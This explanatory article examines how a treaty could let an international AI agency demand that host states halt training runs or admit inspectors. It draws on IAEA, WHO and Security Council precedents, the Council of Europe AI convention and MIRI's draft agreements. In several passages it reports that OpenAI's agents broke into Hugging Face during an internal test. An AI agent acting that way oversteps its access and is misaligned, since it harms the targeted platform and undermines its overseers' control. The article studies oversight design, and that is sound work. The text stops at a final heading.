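# International control requests and inspections of AI facilities: how a treaty could bind host states

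## What a binding request to a host state is, and where AI agreements stand

A control request is a demand by an international authority that a government restrict an AI developer or AI facility within its reach, for example by pausing the training of a model. An inspection request is a demand that the government let outside experts into the facility. As of early December 2026, no known agreement between governments gives anyone the right to make either demand about AI. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties do give international agencies similar rights, and researchers have drafted AI treaties that would copy or extend those rights, so one can describe in some detail how a request would probably proceed.

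Suppose such an AI treaty existed, with an agency to run it and a Director-General at the head of the agency's technical staff. The Director-General comes to believe that a company in one of the member states is training a dangerous model, and wants the run stopped within days. Four things then have to happen, and different people are responsible for them:

1. The Director-General sends the government a request to stop the run. The request has legal weight only if the treaty gives the Director-General standing, which is the right to make a request that the addressee must answer.
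2. The government comes under a duty, or it doesn't. A binding request creates an obligation in international law to comply. A recommendation leaves the government free to decline.
3. The government orders the company to stop, through a minister, a regulator or a court. Whoever signs the order needs a power under national law to do so.
4. The company obeys, or it doesn't. It might stop only part of the run, move the work to another building, or ask a judge to suspend the order.

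A treaty can settle who may make the request and whether it binds the host state. But the order to the company depends on national law and the government's willingness to issue it, and outsiders cannot know whether the company obeyed unless someone can check. If a government accepts the duty and then issues no order, it has broken the treaty, but the training run continues.

### Why the request goes to a government

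Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and those states must perform it in good faith. Consent usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which signals support and commits it to little more than not undermining the treaty, and later ratifies it, which makes it binding. A country that never ratified would therefore have no obligation to the Director-General, even if it had the largest data centre in the world. Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice.

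Companies are not normally parties to treaties. An international agency has no police or courts in the country where a company works, but the government there has both. Treaties of this type therefore put the duty on the state and leave the state to impose a matching duty on the company. Under the Vienna Convention, a government can't excuse a breach by citing its own domestic law, so a state with no statute for stopping a training run can still be in breach for failing to stop one.

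The host state is the state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, the AI facility or developer operates. A single training run may have two host states, because a developer in one country can rent computing capacity in another. This is common enough that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted it for advanced chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes the target as arrangements that let Chinese organisations rent capacity abroad without buying the restricted hardware. The Director-General would then have to write to the government that can shut the building, the government that can give orders to the company's managers, or both. President Trump announced on 20 November that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and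 Putin but offers few results* (2026). If his administration carries that out, American developers and their new data centres will be under the same government, and it will be clear where to send a request about them.

Two agencies supply most of the precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, mainly by comparing governments' declarations with its inspectors' findings. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997, oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of declared stockpiles, and they visit ordinary chemical plants whose products could be used to make weapons.

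### What there would be to stop

Training turns a blank AI model into a useful one. The developer repeatedly runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model, measures its errors, and adjusts the numbers inside it to reduce them. A large training run takes weeks or months and uses many thousands of AI chips, which are processors built to do many multiplications at once. The chips sit in data centres that draw as much power as a town or a city.

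Analysts usually measure a run's size by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. To compare data centres with different hardware, analysts express each centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. A newer chip that does the work of three H100s counts as three.

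An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and in practice developers get perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds on one chip, or close to 8,000 years. On 100,000 H100-equivalents it would take about a month.

This arithmetic is a large part of why people think a control request could work. A run of that size needs a lot of identifiable hardware in a known place for long enough that a government could receive a request and act on it. But the FLOP count is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold will no longer cover some of the models it was meant to cover.

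### The one AI treaty, and how far it reaches

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because it is a treaty on AI, it is the natural place to look for a power like the Director-General's.

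The convention has no such provision, and the hypothetical training run would mostly fall outside its scope anyway. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing is done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). This exclusion usually covers models still in training. The article also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. For unreleased systems, the convention keeps only a weaker commitment that parties share information with each other, "as appropriate", about significant risks, including those that arise in research.

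The convention gives each party a good deal of choice in how it covers companies. Each party declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles to private actors directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union declared that it would cover private actors through its AI Act.

Under Article 26, each party sets up or names its own mechanism to oversee compliance, and must make it independent and give it adequate powers. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party reports on what it has done to a Conference of the Parties, where member governments consult and can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty provides for no inspectors and gives no official the authority to request anything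 about a particular facility. Its closest provision to a power to halt AI activity is Article 16, which requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. But each party judges for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights or democracy, and the clause does not cover training.

Judging by its ratifications, the convention is not in force either. It needs five, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 and one ratification, that of the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so all three required member-state ratifications were still missing. Because of a waiting period, the convention would have entered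 into force on 1 April 2027 if the four missing ratifications had come on 1 December 2026. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified, and China is not on the list.

The United Nations has also set up AI bodies, but their role is to provide evidence and host discussion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report ahead of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva.

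### What companies and governments asked for in September 2026

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported that it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The heads of OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic spoke at the meeting.

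Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. According to Stanciuc, Altman proposed common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also proposed rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts.

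dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic first suggested agreements narrow enough for every member state to support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also suggested common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he called for stronger verification systems and an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents as well. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face agreed about disclosing incidents but worried more about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, which he thought open-source models could help correct.

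These proposals would improve the Director-General's evidence more than they would expand the office's powers. Common tests and incident reports would make it easier to show that a run was dangerous. In the reported remarks, none of the three executives asked for an international body that could require a state to stop one. Altman and Amodei both promised that their companies would slow down when safety required it, and Altman said OpenAI had done so before. Such a promise might stop a run faster than any treaty, but the company decides when it applies, and no government is bound by it if the company changes its mind.

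The governments disagreed about how to regulate AI. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot called for an international framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. White House adviser Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, opposed a global regulatory body. He wanted each government to build its own expertise and to limit international cooperation to sharing best practices.

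The American position probably matters most, because so many of the leading developers are American and a treaty without the United States would not apply to them at home. The Chinese position is less clear than it seems, because a call for stronger frameworks is equally compatible with an agency that can inspect Chinese data centres and one that can't.

### The Trump-Xi talks and what followed

On 24 September, the day after the Council met, Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The talks still produced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, and a channel for the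 two governments to communicate about AI incidents. China confirmed both through Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Trump told reporters the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open American AI up to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the alert channel works, one government might learn of a dangerous run in the other's territory. Neither government has announced any duty to act on such an alert.

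Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold the country back. Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

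International law does not require commitments to be written, so a spoken one between leaders can in principle bind their states. But a commitment needs definite content before anyone can breach it, and so far the guardrails have none. The announcement is evidence that Trump's view has changed since September, though perhaps not by much. At the summit in Shenzhen that same week, he declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. The two statements are consistent if he has in mind a bargain between two governments with no agency above them. Any request to stop a training run would then come from the rival government rather than from a Director-General. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expected the two leaders to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

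## What existing international agencies can demand of a state

An international agency can recommend a measure to a government, ask it for information, call on it to act, order it to act, or act itself. The table gives a treaty clause for each power. The clauses come from four texts:

- The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules for outbreaks that may cross borders.
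- A safeguards agreement lets the IAEA check a state's nuclear material.
- An Additional Protocol is an optional supplement that widens the IAEA's access.
- The UN Charter is the founding treaty of the United Nations.

| Power | Clause | Who decides | Addressee | Trigger | Must the state obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Health Regulations, Article 15 | WHO Director-General | The affected state and other parties | A declared health emergency | No |
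| Ask for information | Additional Protocol, Article 2.c | IAEA staff | A state with a protocol in force | An earlier declaration needs clarifying | Yes |
| Call for action | Model safeguards agreement, paragraph 18 | IAEA Board of Governors | The state that made the agreement | The action is "essential and urgent" for verification | Probably |
| Order | UN Charter, Articles 25 and 41 | Security Council | Any or all UN members | A threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression | Yes |
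| Act directly | UN Charter, Article 42 | Security Council | Members that supply forces | As above, if milder measures would be inadequate | Its consent is unnecessary |

The table lists powers from least to most intrusive, but the more intrusive ones are not always more binding. A government must answer an IAEA question about its uranium mines, for example, but may ignore WHO advice during a pandemic. States have mostly accepted strict duties to report and much looser duties to stop an activity. A request to halt a training run would need a strict duty to stop, which has few precedents.

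### What the IAEA's Board can call for

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, the agency's version of an Executive Council. Thirteen member states hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the other 22 are elected for two years. Under the agency's Statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. The Director General works under the Board's control. A state under suspicion may hold a seat, but it has only one vote and cannot veto the Board's decisions.

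The Board's main powers over a particular state come from that state's safeguards agreement. The model for these agreements, known as INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s. It applies to countries that promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it covers all their peaceful nuclear material. At the end of 2025, only three such countries had no agreement in force, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept such an agreement. These include the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, which have therefore never had to accept the Board's powers in full.

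Paragraph 18 of the model safeguards agreement is the closest the IAEA has to a binding request. If the Board decides, after a report from the Director General, that an action by the state is essential and urgent to verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, it can call on the state to take that action without delay. It can do this even if the state has already begun a formal dispute.

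That last provision matters because disputes are slow to resolve. Under the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, which turns the model into treaty clauses, either side can take most disagreements to a tribunal of three arbitrators for a binding decision. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and those two then have 30 days to choose a chairman. If either step fails, the President of the International Court of Justice can make the appointment. Two months could pass before the tribunal exists, while a large training run can finish in about one. Without something like paragraph 18, a government could dispute a request and let the run finish before anyone heard the case.

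It is debatable whether the state must obey, because paragraph 18 lets the Board "call upon" the state to act but doesn't add that the state shall comply. However, in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that states had to obey a Security Council paragraph with similar wording, which began "Calls upon all States". The court reached this view after considering the paragraph's language, its context and the powers the Council was using. Paragraph 18 should probably be read the same way, because a power to demand urgent action during a dispute would achieve little if the state could decline. VOA's *Urgent That Iran Complies With Nuclear Obligations* reported that the Board used the "essential and urgent" formula on Iran in November 2022, over uranium particles at three undeclared locations.

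But paragraph 18 would be a poor model for stopping a training run, because any action the Board demands under it has to serve verification. The Board could use it to get a building opened or records handed over but, on a natural reading, not to close a reactor on safety grounds.

The rest of the system also avoids interrupting work. Inspectors may not run a facility or give orders to its staff, and a check on an outgoing shipment of nuclear material must not delay the shipment. INFCIRC/66, an older set of rules from the 1960s, forbids the agency to request that a state stop building or operating a main nuclear facility without an explicit decision of the Board. This is about as close as the IAEA's texts come to a control request, but the rule limits what the agency may ask for and does not oblige the state to agree.

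The IAEA has more power over projects it has helped to supply. For these, the Statute lets it approve the design of a facility in advance, require safety measures and, if the state fails to correct a breach, take back the materials. The state accepts these powers in return for the IAEA's help. An AI agency that supplied chips or computing capacity could perhaps make a similar bargain.

If a state ignores the Board, the Board can act under paragraph 19 without proving that the state diverted anything. After giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, the Board only has to find that the agency is unable to verify that there was no diversion. The Board may then report the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly, and the state can't take the finding to arbitration. Under an AI treaty with the same test, the Director-General would not have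 to prove what happened inside a closed data centre.

### Special inspections and consultation

Routine inspections cover places that the state and the agency have agreed in advance. Special inspections can go further. Under paragraph 73 of the model agreement, the agency may make one if it considers the state's information inadequate, even after hearing its explanations and carrying out routine inspections. The agency makes this judgement itself, so a state can't overrule it by insisting that its declarations are complete.

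Under paragraph 77, the state and the agency must consult at once, and the agency may then enter additional locations "in agreement with the State". Disagreements about the need for access can go to the Board or to arbitration, and in urgent cases the Board can act under paragraph 18. A state therefore has no permanent veto, but it can require the Director General to win a Board vote before inspectors enter. North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993 is the best-known case that went to the Board.

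Through consultation, the state also learns which place interests the inspectors. This would be a bigger problem with AI than it is with nuclear material, because an operator could delete the logs of a training run within hours, while traces of uranium can survive for years. An AI treaty that copied paragraph 77 would probably need a separate duty to preserve records from the agency's first contact.

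### Access at 24 hours' or 2 hours' notice

In the 1990s the IAEA looked for ways to strengthen its inspections. According to IAEA material on the reforms, existing agreements already allowed some of the changes, such as environmental sampling and satellite images. But the agency needed new legal authority for access to every part of a state's nuclear industry, from mines to waste. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

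Under the protocol, the agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with its reasons. If inspectors are already visiting a site, they can ask to see any other place on it at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency's staff can make these requests without a Board vote. If a request is based on a discrepancy in the state's declarations, they must first let the state explain it, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

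How much access the agency gets depends on the location:

- On a declared nuclear site, the state must provide access to any place.
- At some other declared locations, such as certain research laboratories, a state that is "unable" to provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.
- At an undeclared location chosen by the agency, inspectors may begin only by taking environmental samples, such as soil or smears of dust. They may look around if the samples leave the question open. If the state can't provide access, it must try to satisfy the agency at an adjacent location or in some other way.

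A secret data centre would be an undeclared location, where the International Atomic Energy Agency's rights are weakest. Dust samples would reveal nothing about a training run, so an AI treaty would need other evidence to start from, perhaps measurements of the building's power use.

The protocol also treats private research more lightly than government research. A state must declare nuclear fuel-cycle research that it funds, specifically authorises or controls, even if the research involves no nuclear material. For other fuel-cycle research, the state must make every reasonable effort to inform the agency, but only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste. Private companies train most of the leading AI models, so an AI treaty that copied this distinction would apply the weaker duty to much of the activity that matters.

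States have been slower to accept these powers than the basic agreement. According to the NPT Briefing Book, 144 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, had protocols in force at the end of 2025. Another 12 states, including Iran, had signed protocols but not brought them into force, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt were in neither group. The United States and China have protocols, but the IAEA's Board let nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to accept. If AI inspections began on the same terms, each government would decide how much of its own industry to open to inspectors.

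### What the WHO's Director-General can do

Article 12 of the International Health Regulations lets the WHO's Director-General decide, without a vote of member states, whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". If the affected state doesn't agree within 48 hours, the question goes to a committee of experts, which only advises. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency although the committee had not reached a consensus.

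In principle, the Director-General can also get information quickly. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. If the organisation learns of an outbreak from another source, such as a news report, it can ask the state to verify it. Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request, and to share the public health information it has.

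But "verification" in the Regulations means only that the state itself confirms what is happening. The WHO has no equivalent of the IAEA's right to send inspectors. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19, wanted the WHO to have authority to investigate outbreak sites without restrictions. Governments left this out of the 2024 amendments, as Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* noted.

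Once there is an emergency, the WHO Director-General issues temporary recommendations on how to respond. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) still defines these as "non-binding advice". Many governments restricted travel in early 2020 although the WHO had advised against it. The binding duties concern preparation and information. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* lists reporting health events, naming a contact point for the WHO, and maintaining the capacity for surveillance and response.

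The 2024 amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies when a communicable disease needs a coordinated international response and is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The amendments also require each state to have a National IHR Authority to coordinate its response under the Regulations, and they set up a committee of states on implementation. The Director-General can still only issue recommendations, even in a pandemic emergency.

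Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time, without the ratifications that most treaties need. WHO lists the amended text as current since 19 September 2025. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, in a joint announcement by its health and state departments, so they don't bind it. A similar rule could bring many countries into an AI agreement quickly, but a government that objected to a new power could still reject that power.

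### The Security Council's power to order

If an agency can't persuade a state, it can turn to the UN Security Council. Wasil and colleagues explain that the IAEA cannot enforce compliance itself and relies on reporting to the Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military action.

The Security Council can bind countries that never joined the relevant arms treaty, because Article 25 of the UN Charter commits all UN members to carry out its decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, Chapter VII allows it to impose measures short of force, such as sanctions (Article 41), or to use force (Article 42). Duties under the Charter prevail over duties under other treaties (Article 103), so a government could not cite a trade agreement to refuse an order.

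The UN Security Council has used Chapter VII of the UN Charter to order a state to stop technical work. Resolution 1737, adopted in December 2006, required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, including research and development. The IAEA's Board had earlier sought a suspension as a voluntary step to build confidence. The Council has also used Chapter VII to bind every state. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to adopt and enforce laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A resolution on AI could similarly order a state to stop one training run, or require every state to regulate large ones.

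The UN Security Council would first have to determine that a threat to the peace exists. The UN Charter doesn't define the term, and the Council has applied it to more than armed conflict. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It could probably do the same for a dangerous AI model if enough members wanted to.

Getting the votes would be much harder. A decision needs nine of the 15 members and no vote against it from a permanent member (the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France). The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so the United States and China could each veto an order to stop a run on their own territory or an ally's. Given American opposition to a global regulator, Chapter VII is a more realistic route for requests to smaller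 host states than for requests to the two countries that matter most. Even if the Council imposed sanctions, each government would have to implement them through national measures.

### Wording that makes a request binding

The plainest way to create a duty is to write that the host state "shall" do something specific. A state that "shall provide" access is in breach if inspectors don't get in, but a state that "shall make every reasonable effort" to provide it can argue that it tried. For a control request, the duty should be to ensure that the run stops, because a state that only had to ask the company to stop could comply by sending a letter, even if the run continued.

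A specific deadline makes it easy to tell when a state is in breach. The International Health Regulations give a state 24 hours to answer a request for verification. The IAEA Statute allows a "reasonable time" to correct a violation, so states can dispute whether that time has run out.

The trigger for an inspection is harder to write. A fixed FLOP threshold would be relatively easy to apply, but developers could stay just below it. A phrase like "dangerous model" would cover more cases but invite more disputes. Paragraph 73 of the IAEA's model agreement is a compromise that allows special inspections if the agency considers its information inadequate. A vague trigger can work if the treaty also specifies who decides whether it has been met.

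The treaty must also say that a dispute does not suspend the duty to comply. Otherwise a government could delay until the tribunal ruled. This rule is harsh on a host state that turns out to be right, since its company may have lost weeks of work on expensive chips. Drafters could address this with a quick review after the stop, or with compensation, while keeping the initial duty to comply.

Finally, someone other than the host state must make the decision. The WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency over a government's objection, and the IAEA's Board can outvote a member. In a chemical weapons challenge inspection, another member state makes the request and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The Security Council's orders bind every state, but any permanent member can veto a proposed order.

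An AI clause that combined these choices might require the host state to ensure that a training run stops within 48 hours if the Executive Council finds, based on the Director-General's report, that the run has passed the agreed threshold without approval. The state would have to comply even if it disputed the finding. Neither the IAEA nor the WHO has a clause like this for the activities it oversees.

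## Who could order what under the draft AI agreements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has published the fullest drafts of an AI treaty. Its researchers believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. They want governments to stop large training runs until someone works out how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. A government that wanted to stop only occasional dangerous runs could also use much of the text, because it specifies who may permit a run, who may pause one and who may overrule those decisions.

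MIRI has published two versions of a draft AI agreement. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revised it that November. MIRI describes the specific numbers in both versions as best guesses. The versions differ most in who sits on the Executive Council.

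### Fifteen governments or two

The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its Executive Council, as described in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote and no veto. The council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members would be a quorum, so six votes could be enough to adopt a measure that the United States and China both opposed.

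The November draft replaces the agency with a "coalition" of member states. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, does the technical work. The Executive Council above it initially has two members, the United States and China. The council can make new decisions only if both agree, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. The council can admit other countries, but each new member would also get a veto, making it harder for the council to act.

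Scher and colleagues say this structure reflects where power lies, since no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and that a small council can change the rules faster. They are probably right that neither country would join an agency in which six other governments could stop its companies. But the new design leaves every other country without a vote. In autumn 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Neither the United States nor China signed. Countries like the signatories could compete for ten elected seats under the September draft, but under the November draft the council could only invite them to join its discussions, without a vote.

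| Power | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency; 30 days' silence counts as approval, unless it extends the time | An American and a Chinese inspector, both in writing |
| Pause a run or a class of runs | The agency | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes the order |
| Change a threshold at once, for thirty days | The Director-General | The Director-General |
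| Keep that change afterwards | A majority of the council | The United States and China together |
| Exempt a type of activity from the limits | Two thirds of the council, if the Director-General considers the activity safe | The technical body, if the Director-General considers the activity safe and neither country vetoes it |
| Approve a challenge inspection | A majority of the council | The United States and China together |
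| Appoint or recall the Director-General | Two thirds of the council | The United States and China together |

### Which runs the thresholds cover

Both drafts set the same limits on training:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the host state must report the run before it starts, and the developer needs approval.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the state must prohibit the run.
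- Above 10^23 FLOP, the state must also prohibit "post-training", which means further training of an existing model. In the November draft, this includes any new training of models that existed before the agreement.

The 10^24 FLOP ceiling is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. The Director-General would not decide whether to allow a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling, because the host state would already have a duty to prevent it. A state that discovered such a run in progress would have to report and halt it, and only the technical body could let it resume. The powers to approve and to pause therefore matter mainly for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

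MIRI set a low limit on training computation partly because it expects training methods to improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that once needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the agency would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. The November draft also bans research that would speed up these improvements. The researchers say they would prefer to regulate models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

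Under the November draft, any set of connected or co-located chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate how much training an unmonitored set could do. They assume that developers use an 8-bit number format, in which an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and get half of that speed in practice. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, in about 7.3 days and the 10^24 ceiling in about two years. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore train a model that needed approval without asking for it.

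Under the same assumptions, a run in a large data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^22 FLOP in 17 minutes and 10^24 in 28 hours, leaving little time to stop it. Small runs don't usually spread efficiently over so many chips, so they would usually take longer than this. Even so, a Director-General who learned of the run after it began would often be too late to stop it, so for runs of this size the power to refuse permission matters more than the power to order a pause.

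### Permission to start

Under the November draft, the host state sends the technical body all the training code and data, with an estimate of the FLOP. The technical body's staff can examine sensitive data under supervision at the facility. If the developer doesn't give them enough access, the technical body can deny the run. After this review, on-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing. They check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list, but the draft doesn't limit their reasons for refusing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, still requires both inspectors.

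An inspector could therefore refuse a run to protect a company at home. The United States and China could deter each other from doing this by threatening to refuse each other's runs. A French or Indian developer would need both countries' signatures, but its own government would have no approval to withhold in return. The technical body would also share information about declared runs with the United States and China. The September draft protected this information better, because the agency would keep it confidential unless it found a violation, and would then tell all the parties enough to judge for themselves.

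The two drafts also differ on what happens when a request goes unanswered. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a developer under the September draft could start a run if the agency had not responded within 30 days. But the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, and the state's only remedy was to appeal an excessive delay to the Director-General or the council. The November draft has no deadline, so a run could not start if even one inspector failed to reply.

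Some domestic inspectors already have this kind of power. Scher and colleagues note that American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. But these inspectors work for the company's own government, and letting a Chinese official block an American company's project would go well beyond that. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, the speaker from MIRI said that measures like these "have been done before to some extent" but warned the audience not to think of them as normal.

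### How a pause order would work

Suppose a Canadian developer gets both signatures for a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100-equivalents. On MIRI's assumptions, the run would take just under six days. On the third day, the technical body asks for a copy of the half-trained model, as the November draft allows. It finds that the model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems and orders a pause.

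Under Article IV, the technical body "can issue an order to pause a training run or class of training runs", but the article doesn't specify who must obey. Canada probably must, because Article I commits each party to carry out the obligations and measures in the agreement. But a Canadian government lawyer could argue that the agreement only lets the technical body issue orders, and that no clause obliges Canada to enforce each one. An explicit duty to ensure that the run stops would remove this doubt.

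The order would not by itself bind the developer, so Canada would need a power under its own law to make the developer stop. Scher and colleagues recognise that governments would have to legislate, and cite the laws the United States passed to carry out the chemical weapons and ozone treaties. In practice, the developer might obey at once because it would need the inspectors' approval for its next run.

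The draft requires little evidence. Monitoring has to indicate "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the technical body decides what counts as worrisome. Article IV doesn't require the body to publish its reasons or show that harm is likely. The body can pause a whole class of runs because of what it saw in one, so a finding about the Canadian model could stop similar projects in Japan and Brazil. Intent is even easier to establish, because Article II presumes that developers who exceed the limits without authorisation are trying to build superintelligence.

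Article IV gives Canada no right of appeal. The agreement has a separate dispute process, but Article IV doesn't say whether the pause continues during a dispute. In September's draft, the appeal against delay covered only the wait for approval, not a pause. Canada's best chance would be to persuade the United States or China to veto the order.

If the developer were American, the United States could cast that veto itself. The power to pause is therefore weakest in the two countries with the most advanced AI, the same problem that the Security Council has. The council's veto over the technical body doesn't apply when inspectors refuse permission for a run, because the inspectors represent their governments. China could therefore keep an American run from starting but couldn't make sure that one already under way stopped. The same would be true of the United States and a Chinese run.

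A pause order also covers only training. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents this year occurred while companies were testing their systems. A model under test may already have finished training, and a pause in training would not stop it from acting. MIRI would prevent anyone from training such a model. Scher and colleagues accept that, once dangerous models exist, governments would also have to control their use, which would take more invasive measures. They judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to need this. Governments signing an agreement now would need to revisit that judgement.

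### Thirty days of new rules

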